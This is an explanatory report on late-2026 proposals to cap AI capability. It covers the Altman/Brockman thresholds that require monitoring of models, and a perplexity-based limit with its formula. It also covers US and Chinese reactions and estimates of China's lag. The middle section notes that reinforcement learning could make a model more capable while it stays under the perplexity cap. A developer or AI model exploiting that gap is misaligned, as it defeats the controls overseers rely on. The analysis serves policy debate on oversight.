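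On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. They want companies to agree on capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The main requirement for the first threshold would be that people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, without knowing whether other laboratories were following similar standards.

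Their main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested the measure, and The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports his expectation that AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

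A limit on perplexity alone would leave a large gap, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay at the limit while its model became steadily more powerful.

Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could catch some of these gains. An agreement with China faces a further difficulty because someone has to run the test on the actual model. Each country would have to disclose its best unreleased systems or trust the other's figures.

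### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

Trump rejected a slowdown. The day after Amodei's first essay appeared, he told reporters, "We're leading China in AI", and said he wanted to keep it that way, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies they could slow down without anyone's permission. He also suspected them of wanting protection from lawsuits.

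After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". That is longer than most measurements of that lead, and it weakens his argument against slowing down, because a country with a bigger lead can slow down with less risk of losing it.

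ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from American models' answers, published techniques and methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies held back their finished models for six more months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the real gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' compute or research methods would shrink the American lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

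This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown gives China the lead, though it rests on an estimate of how well China would have done without American models to learn from. It is also weaker if Chinese spies can see unreleased models. Trump's fear is much more reasonable for a long halt in American training, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up and could then continue on their own.

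The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation is easy to believe because Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on it. Fist and colleagues likewise want to extend the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. That leverage might persuade China to negotiate, but a freeze would then lock in China's disadvantage. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable nuclear forces when they signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, so neither had to accept permanent inferiority.

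The voluntary delays so far are too short to show whether either government's fears are justified. A six-week delay is about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead, and about a ninth of one year, the minimum lead Trump claims.
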